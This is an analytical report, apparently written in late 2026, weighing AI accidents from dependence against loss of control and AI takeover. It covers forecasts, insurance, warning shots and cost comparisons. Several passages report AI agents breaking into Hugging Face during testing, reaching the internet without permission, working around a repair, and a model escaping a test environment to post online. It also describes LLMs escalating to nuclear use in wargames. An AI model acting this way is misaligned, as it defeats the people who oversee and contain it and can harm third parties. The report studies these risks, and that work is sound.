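The best evidence on accidental escalation comes from simulations. In a wargame the RAND Corporation published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let five language models make decisions for imaginary countries. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

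These studies identify a possible mechanism, but not how often it would occur. The models in the 2024 study are now old, no army had trained them for the job, and a model writing about an imaginary war may behave differently from one connected to real forces. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement does not stop a president from acting on a false warning from an AI system.

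Accidental nuclear war is the most plausible way for an accident from dependence to kill a million people quickly. It could happen if people trusted a system for just a few minutes without time to check it, even if there were no long outage or failed repair.

### Several harms at once

Accidents could also contribute to catastrophe more slowly. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explores what could happen if AI caused several kinds of harm that made each other worse. Bales uses "catastrophe" to mean an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction or a permanent dictatorship could qualify, but a million deaths would not be enough.

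His model is conditional on three assumptions about the coming decades:

- No person, company or country dominates the world, at least at first.
- Change is fast but slow enough for people to keep up with it, perhaps with the help of AI tools.
- AI agents become common, but none has unlimited ambitions or pursues harmless goals by radically unexpected means.

The first of Bales's three claims is that AI will cause several distinct harms, among them cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment, concentrated wealth and accidents. He points out that AI could increase the harm from accidents in two ways. It could make more mistakes than people but be cheap enough that companies use it anyway, or it could make fewer mistakes but bring down a whole interconnected system when it does fail.

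The second claim is that the harms together will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects, because some of them weaken society's ability to respond to the rest. Bales gives four mechanisms. Inequality can lead to unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid did to British hospitals. Rich people can protect themselves, so those with the power to fix a problem may not notice it. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what has gone wrong. For example, if an AI failure closed a city's public hospitals, the government might be too busy with cyberattacks to help, while the city's richest residents went to private clinics.

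The third claim is that the combined harm will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Bales describes three possible outcomes. A small group could gain extreme and lasting power. People could hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody steers society any more. Or an AI takeover that would have failed against a healthy society could succeed against a weakened one.

Bales aims only to show that this scenario is plausible enough to deserve study. He deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and leaves aside the benefits of AI and the interactions that would reduce harm. A scenario that depends on three plausible claims can still be improbable. If the first claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the second 50 per cent given the first, and the third 5 per cent given both, the chance of all three being true would be 2 per cent.

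His third assumption is also less plausible now than when he finished the paper in February 2025. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face while trying to pass a test, which suggests that AI systems could threaten human control without a polycrisis weakening society first. The breach doesn't refute his model, since takeover is one of its possible endings.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, separately developed a similar idea. She distinguishes decisive existential risks from accumulative ones. In a decisive risk, an advanced AI system causes one overwhelming event, such as a takeover. In an accumulative risk, smaller harms gradually make a society less resilient, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. An accident from dependence could be one of the smaller harms or the final shock. Bales notes that Kasirzadeh uses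 systems analysis and illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040, which she acknowledges is speculative.

Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly a society recovers. Suppose each accident removes ten points from a society's capacity to respond, measured out of 100, and that it regains a fixed share r of its total loss before the next accident. The loss then levels off at

10/r.

If the society regains half its loss each time, it is never down by more than 20 points, but if it regains only a tenth, the loss gradually approaches 100. These numbers are invented, and neither philosopher shows that real societies are close to the second case. Airlines and hospitals resumed normal work within days or weeks of the CrowdStrike failure, so accidents would have to become much more frequent, or recovery much slower, before the damage built up.

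Some people inside the industry nonetheless find a gradual decline more likely than a single disaster. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay by a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, sorts bad futures into misuse, loss of control, concentrated power, a shift towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" with no single cause. Its author guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, it will be through the hot mess. This guess doesn't indicate how likely a bad outcome is.

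### Forecasts of a major accident

The closest thing to a forecast of a major technological failure is a question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* sets a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, in 2021 dollars. In January 2025, the median forecast from 135 people was 75 per cent, and by October Metaculus showed 80 per cent. If accidents happen at a constant rate, 80 per cent over the remaining six years or so implies about one every four years, slightly more often than the one every five years assumed above.

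A second Metaculus question raises the threshold to 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. The median forecast rose from 25 per cent in December 2024, when only 36 people had answered, to 40 per cent in October 2025.

*Probability of AI caused disaster*, a LessWrong post, explains what counts for these two questions. The AI system has to behave unexpectedly, so a disaster that a human ordered it to cause does not qualify. Neither does one caused by human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. This second exclusion is very strict, because investigators nearly always find that someone missed a warning or gave a system too much access, as OpenAI did before the July breach. An outage caused by an AI service losing power would not qualify either, since the AI system would not have misbehaved. A forecaster who read the rules closely should probably give less than 80 per cent, even if they expect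 an accident of that size.

The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, it asked how likely an AI-driven event was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough chance of about 16 per cent by 2031 and between 31 and 35 per cent by 2035.

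The institute's figure is much lower than the 80 per cent on Metaculus, partly because a $5 billion outage would count for Metaculus but not for the institute. The different damage thresholds cannot explain the whole gap, however. Metaculus forecasters gave a 40 per cent chance to an event with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032, and any such event would also pass the institute's threshold. The institute's question was also broader, since it covered attacks as well as malfunctions. The two groups evidently disagree, and the institute's figure deserves more weight for very large accidents because only about 40 people had answered the Metaculus question about them.

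There is no comparable second opinion on how likely a billion-dollar accident is. The record of conventional software suggests that one involving AI is likely before 2032. It is much less certain that anyone could show that an AI malfunction caused it.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked what would cause the event. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted weapons came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate attacks with AI weapons. The institute does not say how much of the 62 per cent comes from infrastructure accidents. The figure also does not measure dependence, since AI can damage a power grid that could have run without AI.

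### What insurers expect

Insurers have to price rare losses, so their behaviour is also evidence. Several have started to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet.

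An insurer may exclude a risk because it expects large claims, because it cannot estimate them, or because many clients might claim at once, which was Kalinich's worry about AI providers. We therefore can't tell from an exclusion alone how likely the insurer thinks a loss is. Liability exclusions also mostly concern lawsuits over what an AI system produced or did, so we can learn little from them about interrupted services.

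*Cloud Down* (2018), a scenario by Lloyd's and the modelling company AIR Worldwide, is a better guide to the cost of losing an AI provider. It estimates that if one of the three largest cloud companies went offline in the United States for three to six days, businesses would lose between $6.9 billion and $14.7 billion, of which insurers would pay between $1.5 billion and $2.8 billion. The same outage would cost more today because companies rely on the cloud far more than they did in 2018. It would still be a major technological failure but not a catastrophe. Losing a single AI provider would probably do less damage because fewer services would stop working.

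The share that insurers pay falls as the disaster grows. In the Lloyd's blackout scenario, they pay between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion, less than a tenth of the total cost. People and companies without insurance would bear nearly all the damage from a very large accident, so insurers have little reason to estimate its probability.

### Estimates of catastrophe and loss of control

No estimate for the most severe harms uses exactly this report's definitions of catastrophe and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no probability of its own for either large accidents or loss of control. The best-known survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, asked AI researchers about extinction or an equally lasting loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the question's wording and results. Samotsvety (2024), a group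 of forecasters with a strong record, included AI among possible precursors of existential risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports the views of 22 people the institute chose because they disagreed. In the *Ragnarök Question Series* on Metaculus, Tamay asked whether a global catastrophe would be due to an AI failure if one occurred.

| Who answered | Harm | Probability |
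|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues: experts, late 2025 | Catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2030 | About 17%, or 9% with practical safeguards |
| Forecasting Research Institute: median expert, mid-2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute: the same experts | The same, by 2100 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
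| Grace and colleagues: 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Samotsvety: six forecasters, October 2024 | AI as a precursor of existential risk | 9.7%, with answers from 1% to 40% |
| Forecasting Research Institute: 22 participants | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% among the concerned, 0.12% among the sceptical |
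| Tamay: 368 forecasters, October 2024 | AI failure as the cause, if a global catastrophe occurs | 35% |

Estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe depend heavily on the threshold used. For Saeri and colleagues, a catastrophe could be a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or an equally grave harm to something like democracy or privacy. A misaligned system could therefore cause one without killing anybody, as in Amodei's description of a swarm that takes over the internet. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people. Someone could consistently accept a 17 per cent chance of the first kind of catastrophe and a chance well under 1 per cent of the second over the same five years.

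The estimates also depend on how the answers are averaged. In the 2023 survey, a few very high answers raise the mean to more than three times the median. Samotsvety's aggregate is lower than the mean of its six answers, which is about 17 per cent. One of its forecasters said they wavered between 0.2 and 20 per cent.

In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's probability was 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12 per cent. An average of the two would represent neither group's view. Both groups answered the same question, and neither wording nor averaging can explain the gap. The concerned group were all specialists and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, so the gap may reflect knowledge of AI, skill at forecasting, or the beliefs that lead people to specialise in AI risk.

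Saeri and colleagues come closest to directly comparing accidents with loss of control, because their experts rated all 24 risks on one scale. Assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards, the experts saw no large difference between the two. They gave misaligned AI a 9 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The figure for AI systems failing to perform reliably, especially in critical applications, lies between 5 and 10 per cent, since every risk received at least 5 per cent and this one was not among the five that received more than 10 per cent.

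These figures are less reliable than they look. Different experts rated different risks, because each rated only those they considered themselves qualified to judge. They also had to imagine the safeguards themselves, and some probably imagined stronger ones than others. The largest risk on the list, at 21.5 per cent without new safeguards, was dangerous capabilities. That category includes misuse, misalignment and system failure, so it cannot be assigned to either dependence or loss of control.

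Unreliable AI also differs from dependence on AI. One expert connected the two, writing that a catastrophe was possible if "fragile AI components underpin critical national infrastructure or defense systems without fallback mechanisms". The survey had a separate category for overreliance, which ranked eighth among the experts' greatest concerns but only 20th for severity. That category combines emotional attachment to chatbots with the unsafe use of AI in emergencies, so it doesn't measure dependence either.

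None of these surveys gives a separate estimate of the chance that an accident from dependence will kill a million people. That chance is almost certainly lower than the 5 to 10 per cent given for unreliable AI, because that figure would also count a $100 billion loss with no deaths. Judging by the death rates in New York and Puerto Rico, the chance of an outage killing a million people by 2030 is probably well below 1 per cent. Accidental war could add to that risk, but none of the surveys estimates its probability separately.

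## Would a major accident make a later catastrophe less likely?

Many people who worry about AI hope for a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger in time to act on it. They expect such an event to shift public opinion and push governments and companies to adopt safeguards they had resisted. If they are right, people might be safer after a decade of small AI disasters than after a decade without any.

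A major accident would make a later catastrophe less likely only if investigators identify its cause and institutions act before the later danger arrives. The accident also has to resemble that danger, so that guarding against one helps guard against the other. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, calls for historical case studies of what leads to effective change after a warning shot.

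### Two past warnings

On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Controllers did not keep aircraft apart in that airspace, so the pilots had to see and avoid each other. The cause was plain, and more collisions were likely as traffic grew and jets made it faster. Congress paid for more radar and controllers, but it did not create the agency that became the FAA until 1958, after two more collisions that spring had killed about 60 people.

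The reform lasted partly because new accidents kept informing it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes the American system, in which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates incidents and the FAA then writes rules. The aviation industry survived each of its many crashes and could learn from them, but people can't count on surviving an AI takeover and getting another chance to prevent one.

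The Soviet nuclear industry had clearer warnings before the Chernobyl disaster but failed to heed them. In November 1975, an accident at the Leningrad plant destroyed a fuel channel in an RBMK reactor, the type later installed at Chernobyl. The authorities did not pass the lessons on to operators at other plants. In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly raise its power. The designers told the other plants and promised changes, but didn't make them. In April 1986, the same fault contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl.

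The designers knew about the same fault and had three years to fix it, but nobody outside the industry both knew about it and had the power to force a repair. AI companies also hold most of the information about their own near misses, although journalists and courts can get some of it.

These two cases show that reform is possible and that it can fail, but not how often either happens. Sienicki and Sienicki respond similarly to the claim that institutions will adapt to AI, arguing that past adaptation does not settle whether the safeguards in a particular deployment will be good enough.

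A third case is mixed. After deleted files halted American flights in January 2023, the FAA put a delay between its main and backup databases and required a second person to be present during work on them. In November 2026, a contractor's work brought down a different part of the same ageing network. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) quotes the FAA administrator, Bryan Bedford, as saying the system has "been broken for 25 years". The FAA had made sensible repairs to the database, but one contractor's mistake could still stop the whole country's flights.

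### Why people ignore some warnings

Anyone who counts on a warning shot also has to explain why people ignored earlier ones. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several from the nine months before the Hugging Face breach. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations. Congress held a hearing in response, but it also covered quantum and cloud computing. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed deep in a 244-page document that Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without instruction.

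The post suggests that the July breach got more attention because the companies themselves stressed that it mattered. That may be part of the explanation, though the breach also had a well-known victim and involved a previously unknown security flaw. If the post is right, companies have a lot of control over which incidents become warnings, and they have obvious reasons to keep some quiet.

Even when a company speaks up about an accident, the attention may not be enough to prevent a later catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build very advanced AI and finds that a warning shot changes little unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose. It can even speed up the race when competitors rate their own success above a rival's. A company that considers itself the careful one might respond to a rival's accident by trying harder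 to get there first. The paper suggests that a warning shot would help if it were severe enough to bring in outside liability rules or agreements to share extreme profits. The model assumes idealised players, and real companies also respond to embarrassment, staff departures and the fear of regulation.

### The doomed climber

If small disasters teach people how to avoid large ones, preventing the small ones could be a mistake. In the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne defend a similar conclusion. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. Giving it to her would be wrong, because it would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

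Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. If AI is likely to be more powerful at its first failure, the world as a whole is likely to end up worse off.
3. With safety measures in place, you should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If you expect an action to make things go worse, you shouldn't take it.

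It follows that people should not adopt AI safety measures. If a failure this year would kill 10,000 people and the death toll doubles with each year of progress, a measure that delays the first failure by six years raises the toll to 640,000.

Cappelen and colleagues offer the argument as a puzzle, and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They do not object to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

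An optimist would reject the first premise, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. If the chance of failure were 1 per cent this year and halved every year, the total chance of failure would be only about 2 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep up such progress, because safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and each step towards perfection is harder than the one before, whereas doing damage takes no precision. AI could help with safety too, but the balance between safety and danger would fluctuate, and a single bad period might be enough to cause a failure.

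These are reasons to expect failure, but they don't make it certain. The argument is weaker without that certainty, but it still holds in the example above. A safety measure with an even chance of preventing failure altogether would leave 320,000 expected deaths, compared with 10,000 without the measure.

The second premise is weaker because the first failure alone is not enough to judge how the whole world will go. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, you obviously should, even though the first attack will then be the one on the town and fifteen times deadlier. People who die in an early failure count as much as people who die later, and their deaths don't by themselves protect anyone else.

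The authors accept this about the village but reply that AI may be different, because an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one. AI that seems safe might also attract more money and so bring the final disaster forward. They admit that the overall effect is complicated.

So the argument works only if warning shots do. Suppose an early failure kills h people and reduces the chance of a later disaster by d, and that the later disaster would kill H people. The early failure saves lives on average only if

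d × H > h.

If the early failure kills 10,000 people (h) and the later disaster would kill one million (H), the failure has to cut the chance of the disaster by more than one percentage point to prevent more deaths than it causes, on average. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, a cut of just over one in 800,000 is enough. Such a low threshold doesn't make the argument strong, because an early failure could also raise the risk by that much, for instance by speeding up the race or exhausting a government. Nobody can estimate effects that small, or even say whether they would raise or lower the risk, while the 10,000 deaths are not in doubt.

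People may also learn nothing from an early failure, as at Leningrad. Some would argue the opposite of the climber case, that a worse first failure is better because people learn more from it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb end worse, they will make every later climb end worse too. They concede they have no decisive reply to someone who thinks a mild fall would change nothing and a serious one would end climbing for good.

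The argument is weakest against measures that limit the damage whenever a failure comes. Cappelen and colleagues say that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, since the climber can grab them as she falls. Similarly, a hospital that keeps paper procedures can protect its patients from some of the harm if its AI system fails. The procedures do not make the system more powerful, though they may make managers more willing to rely on it. The argument is stronger against training that stops a model from cheating in ways its developers can see, because such training can remove the early warnings without removing the cause.

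### What changed after the Hugging Face breach

The breach met the conditions for a warning shot better than any earlier AI incident. Investigators established most of the facts within weeks, and the breach revealed the danger of losing control of AI on a small scale. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning.

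People still disagreed about the cause. In WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objects that switching off safeguards was "a human decision", and that talk of a rogue AI draws some criticism away from the company. If he is right, the remedy is stricter rules for companies. Developers also need better training methods if the fault lay in how the models were trained, and the evidence supports both explanations.

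OpenAI changed some of its practices quickly. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave two reasons for stronger safeguards, the breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's highest level of concern for hacking ability. OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in training, which eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls narrower than the word implies. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it evaluated smaller ones.

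OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main safety document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Better rules would help only if the company followed them. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts thought the existing framework might already have required OpenAI to pause development of the models involved.

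Two employees had also warned OpenAI executives months before the breach that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The breach made that reply embarrassing, but the commercial pressure remained. A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to push for a speedy rollout of one of the models involved (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026).

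Politicians reacted quickly too. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records.

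As drafted, the bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. But the breach began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill was still in committee in late November.

The other main proposal, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft from June, before the breach. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that one of its two sponsors was rewriting it to expand the reporting of safety incidents and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes. House Republicans hoped to pass a separate bill before the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027, according to Antipov. Their bill would set up a federal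 centre for AI standards with $100 million a year. None of these bills had become law by the beginning of December.

Public opinion did seem to matter. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from the November elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Data centres raise local worries about power and land, so these voters weren't all thinking about loss of control. Democrats will control both houses from January and have promised to make AI a priority. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, also says in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk.

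Congress took two years to act after the Grand Canyon collision, so it is not unusual for less than five months to pass without a law. But two years may be too slow for AI. If Christiano is right that the risk of takeover within three years is high, much of that period would be over before a law passed in late 2028 came into force.

### What followed the November outages

The response to the ground stop was faster and involved far more money. The Department of Transportation had asked for $30 billion the day before the failure. By that evening, transportation secretary Sean Duffy wanted much more, and four days later the government requested $50.1 billion. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Admin Officially Requests $50B for Air Traffic System*, gives the breakdown:

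| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Digital systems, telecommunications and traffic management | $10.1 billion |
| Airport infrastructure | $10 billion |
| Airport terminals | $10 billion |
| Five new control centres to replace 22 old ones | $10 billion |
| Up to 140 control towers | $10 billion |

About four-fifths of the money would go to buildings and airports, which had little to do with the misconfigured router. Some of it may be worth spending, but officials asked for it before anyone had determined the cause. AviationPros' *Aviation Funding Becomes Political Football in Lame-Duck Session* quotes House speaker Mike Johnson as saying, "We don't really need any investigation to understand we need further investment". Senior Democrats replied that $9 billion of the $14.4 billion already provided for air traffic control was unspent.

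Democratic senators on the commerce committee asked for changes that addressed the actual fault more directly. FedScoop's *FAA details $50B request as lawmaker pushback grows* reports that they wanted the FAA to stop installing new routers until it had better testing, independent validation, a backup shown to take over when needed, and a way to undo a failed change. The request was well timed, because only 69 of the new routers were in operation and more than 3,600 conversions are planned.

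At a Senate hearing on 2 December, Duffy called the outage "our vendor's error" but admitted that the FAA had supervised its contractors poorly. AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that L3Harris, the contractor, had still not handed over its logs. Duffy's department has asked its inspector general to investigate the company. In Rice's *Analysts Call For Investigation, Audit On US Nationwide Outages*, the aviation lawyer Erin Applebaum argues that a congressional committee or an outside expert should oversee such investigations, because organisations that investigate themselves take shortcuts.

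The most ambitious proposal came from the journalist Garrison Lovely, who called in The Guardian for a freeze on frontier AI development. The excerpt in his newsletter, Obsolete, relies as much on hacking as on the outages. Lovely writes that apparent amateurs have used AI to break into more than 100 companies, in some cases for as little as $50 each. A freeze that worked would slow both the discovery of software flaws and progress toward an AI takeover. But the outages are weak support for a freeze, because only the NSA's has a confirmed link to flaws that AI helped find. If people see the outages as an AI disaster and then learn that the flights stopped because of work to replace a copper line, they may take the next warning less seriously.

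In a Council on Foreign Relations podcast of 2 December, *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?*, Adam Segal said the Microsoft outage seemed to have come from patching a vulnerability. Microsoft had already traced it to a defect that had been dormant since July. When specialists are still unsure what caused an outage, the public is unlikely to draw the right lesson from it.

### Learning the wrong lesson

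If everyone learned exactly what went wrong with the routers, the FAA would test its changes, keep working backups, and have staff who could undo a bad installation within minutes. Flights would become more reliable, but the risk of an AI takeover would hardly change. Unlike a faulty router, an AI agent may look for a way around a repair, as OpenAI's agents did within two days. Studying router failures also won't teach anyone how to tell whether a model is hiding its aims. Some measures do help against both dangers, such as dividing networks into separate zones and keeping staff who can run a service by hand.

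Outages could even make loss of control more likely, because when AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, the obvious response is to have AI fix them too. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that when OpenAI disclosed the July breach, it argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams repair weaknesses "at machine speed". Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the attack showed that defenders need near-frontier tools within hours or even minutes. His company had used a Chinese model to fight the intrusion.

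Within a week of the disclosure, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defence. Many of them had also signed a letter urging the government not to ban models that anyone can download. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) notes that AI safety advocates find such models especially worrying, because users can sometimes remove the safeguards and a release is almost impossible to reverse. So an event that safety advocates had long feared became an argument for making capable models more widely available.

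The companies have a point, since a defender without AI will lose to an attacker who has it. But an agent that repairs live systems needs permission to change them, and that permission makes a misbehaving agent dangerous. Organisations could let AI find flaws and write patches while people decide what to install. That would be slower, and after a week like the one in November, many managers will want to let AI install the patches itself.

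Governments could also try to learn from near misses before a disaster happens. The 2025 paper on an incident regime proposes that AI companies set out a "national security case" for each system and report any event that weakens a claim in it. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. If OpenAI had claimed in its case that its tests were isolated, this rule would have required it to report the event more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff would still have had to recognise that the event mattered, which they failed to do after a later alert in June.

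## How should accidents be weighed against other AI risks?

Governments and companies have to decide how much to spend on preventing large accidents and how much on preventing loss of control, even though nobody knows which will come first. They can compare the two risks by expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

### An illustrative comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and a 0.01 per cent chance each year of an AI takeover that kills all eight billion people alive. The expected toll of the accident is

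0.05 × 1,000 = 50 deaths a year,

and the expected toll of takeover is

0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 deaths a year.

The accident is 500 times more likely than takeover, but takeover's expected toll is 16,000 times larger. The expected tolls would be equal only if the yearly chance of takeover were about six in a billion.

Money should go where it prevents the most harm, which may not be where the expected toll is highest. People already know how to make accidents rarer, for instance by keeping manual control rooms open, while research on controlling AI may achieve very little. Suppose the same money could cut the accident risk by 20 per cent or the takeover risk by only 0.1 per cent. Spending it on takeover would still prevent more expected deaths, 800 a year compared with 10.

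The result depends on how likely takeover is:

| Yearly chance of takeover | Expected deaths a year | Cut in takeover risk needed to save 10 lives a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 0.00125% |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 0.125% |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 1.25% |
| 6 in a billion | 50 | 20% |

If the takeover programme achieves its 0.1 per cent cut, it saves more lives than the accident programme as long as the yearly chance of takeover is above about one in 800,000.

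The accident side of this comparison leaves out financial losses, which make up most of the harm from outages. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it assesses safety rules. Microsoft's outage in November 2026 cost an estimated $7 billion, which is equivalent to roughly 500 deaths at that rate. One such outage a year would count for about ten times as much as the 50 expected deaths.

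It also leaves out accidental war. If AI in military command created a 0.001 per cent yearly chance of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, 20 times that of the ordinary accident. Accidental war could therefore account for most of the expected deaths from accidents, and its probability is about as hard to estimate as that of takeover.

The estimated toll from AI takeover may be too high, because AI systems could take power without killing everyone. If only one takeover in ten killed everyone, the expected toll from those takeovers would be 80,000. But the estimate also leaves out people who would survive under permanent AI rule, and the generations who would never be born after an extinction. None of these changes comes close to closing the 16,000-fold gap.

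### Can anyone act on a probability this small?

To rank the two risks, a decision-maker doesn't need an exact probability of catastrophe, only a view on whether the yearly chance is above one in 800,000, the level at which the ranking changes. This helps to answer the objection that nobody can measure a 0.01 per cent chance of something that has never happened. Christiano himself calls such numbers subjective. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, the sceptical group gave a 0.12 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. Spread evenly over about 75 years, that is roughly one in 60,000 a year, more than ten times the level at which the ranking changes.

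This answers the objection about the probability but not a similar one about the 0.1 per cent cut. Nobody can observe how much a research programme reduces the risk of takeover, and the programme might increase it, for example by making AI systems look safe enough for companies to give them more access. If the programme had a 51 per cent chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 per cent and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected saving would fall from 800 lives a year to 16. At even odds, it would be zero.

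Accident prevention has an advantage because managers can test a fallback with a drill. Research on control is easier to justify when it allows a similar test, such as letting an agent try to escape from a sealed network and counting how often the monitors detect the attempt.

Another objection is that tiny chances of vast losses could dominate every decision. "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates the problem. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying. But however small Pascal thinks the chance is that the promise is true, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. In the same way, anyone who claims that a project slightly reduces the chance of extinction could demand the whole budget.

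But governments act on chances of about this size. The US nuclear regulator aims to keep the chance of core damage at a reactor below about one in 10,000 a year, the same as the invented chance of takeover. NASA tracks asteroids more than a kilometre wide, although one hits the Earth only about once in 500,000 years. These policies are based on engineering or astronomy, while estimates of takeover rest on judgment. Still, that judgment is less speculative than the mugger's promise, because agents in the July breach carried out some of the steps a takeover would require.

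An official could reasonably ignore any risk below a minimum, such as one in a million a year. She would then never act on a chance of six in a billion, however large the expected loss. But the minimum has to apply to the total risk. A thousand different paths to takeover, each with a chance of one in ten million, add up to a chance of one in 10,000, and she would ignore all of them if she judged each path separately.

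### Present harms and limited attention

AI failures have already killed people and destroyed data, while AI takeover remains a forecast. Brookings' July 2025 essay *Are AI existential risks real* argues that policymakers and researchers should therefore spend most of their time on more urgent harms, especially when resources are scarce. It accepts that nobody has worked out how to align very capable AI and that companies will have to do so before they build such systems, but says there is "plenty of time" for this.

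That judgment rested on the state of AI in mid-2025. Brookings cited a disappointing model from OpenAI and a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce general intelligence. It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as a human technician.

The researchers may still be right about scaling, but the claim about AI research is out of date. In a later study of Anthropic, METR attributed most of a recent acceleration to help from AI, though with large uncertainty. Anyone who put off work on control because AI was far from helping with research now has a reason to start.

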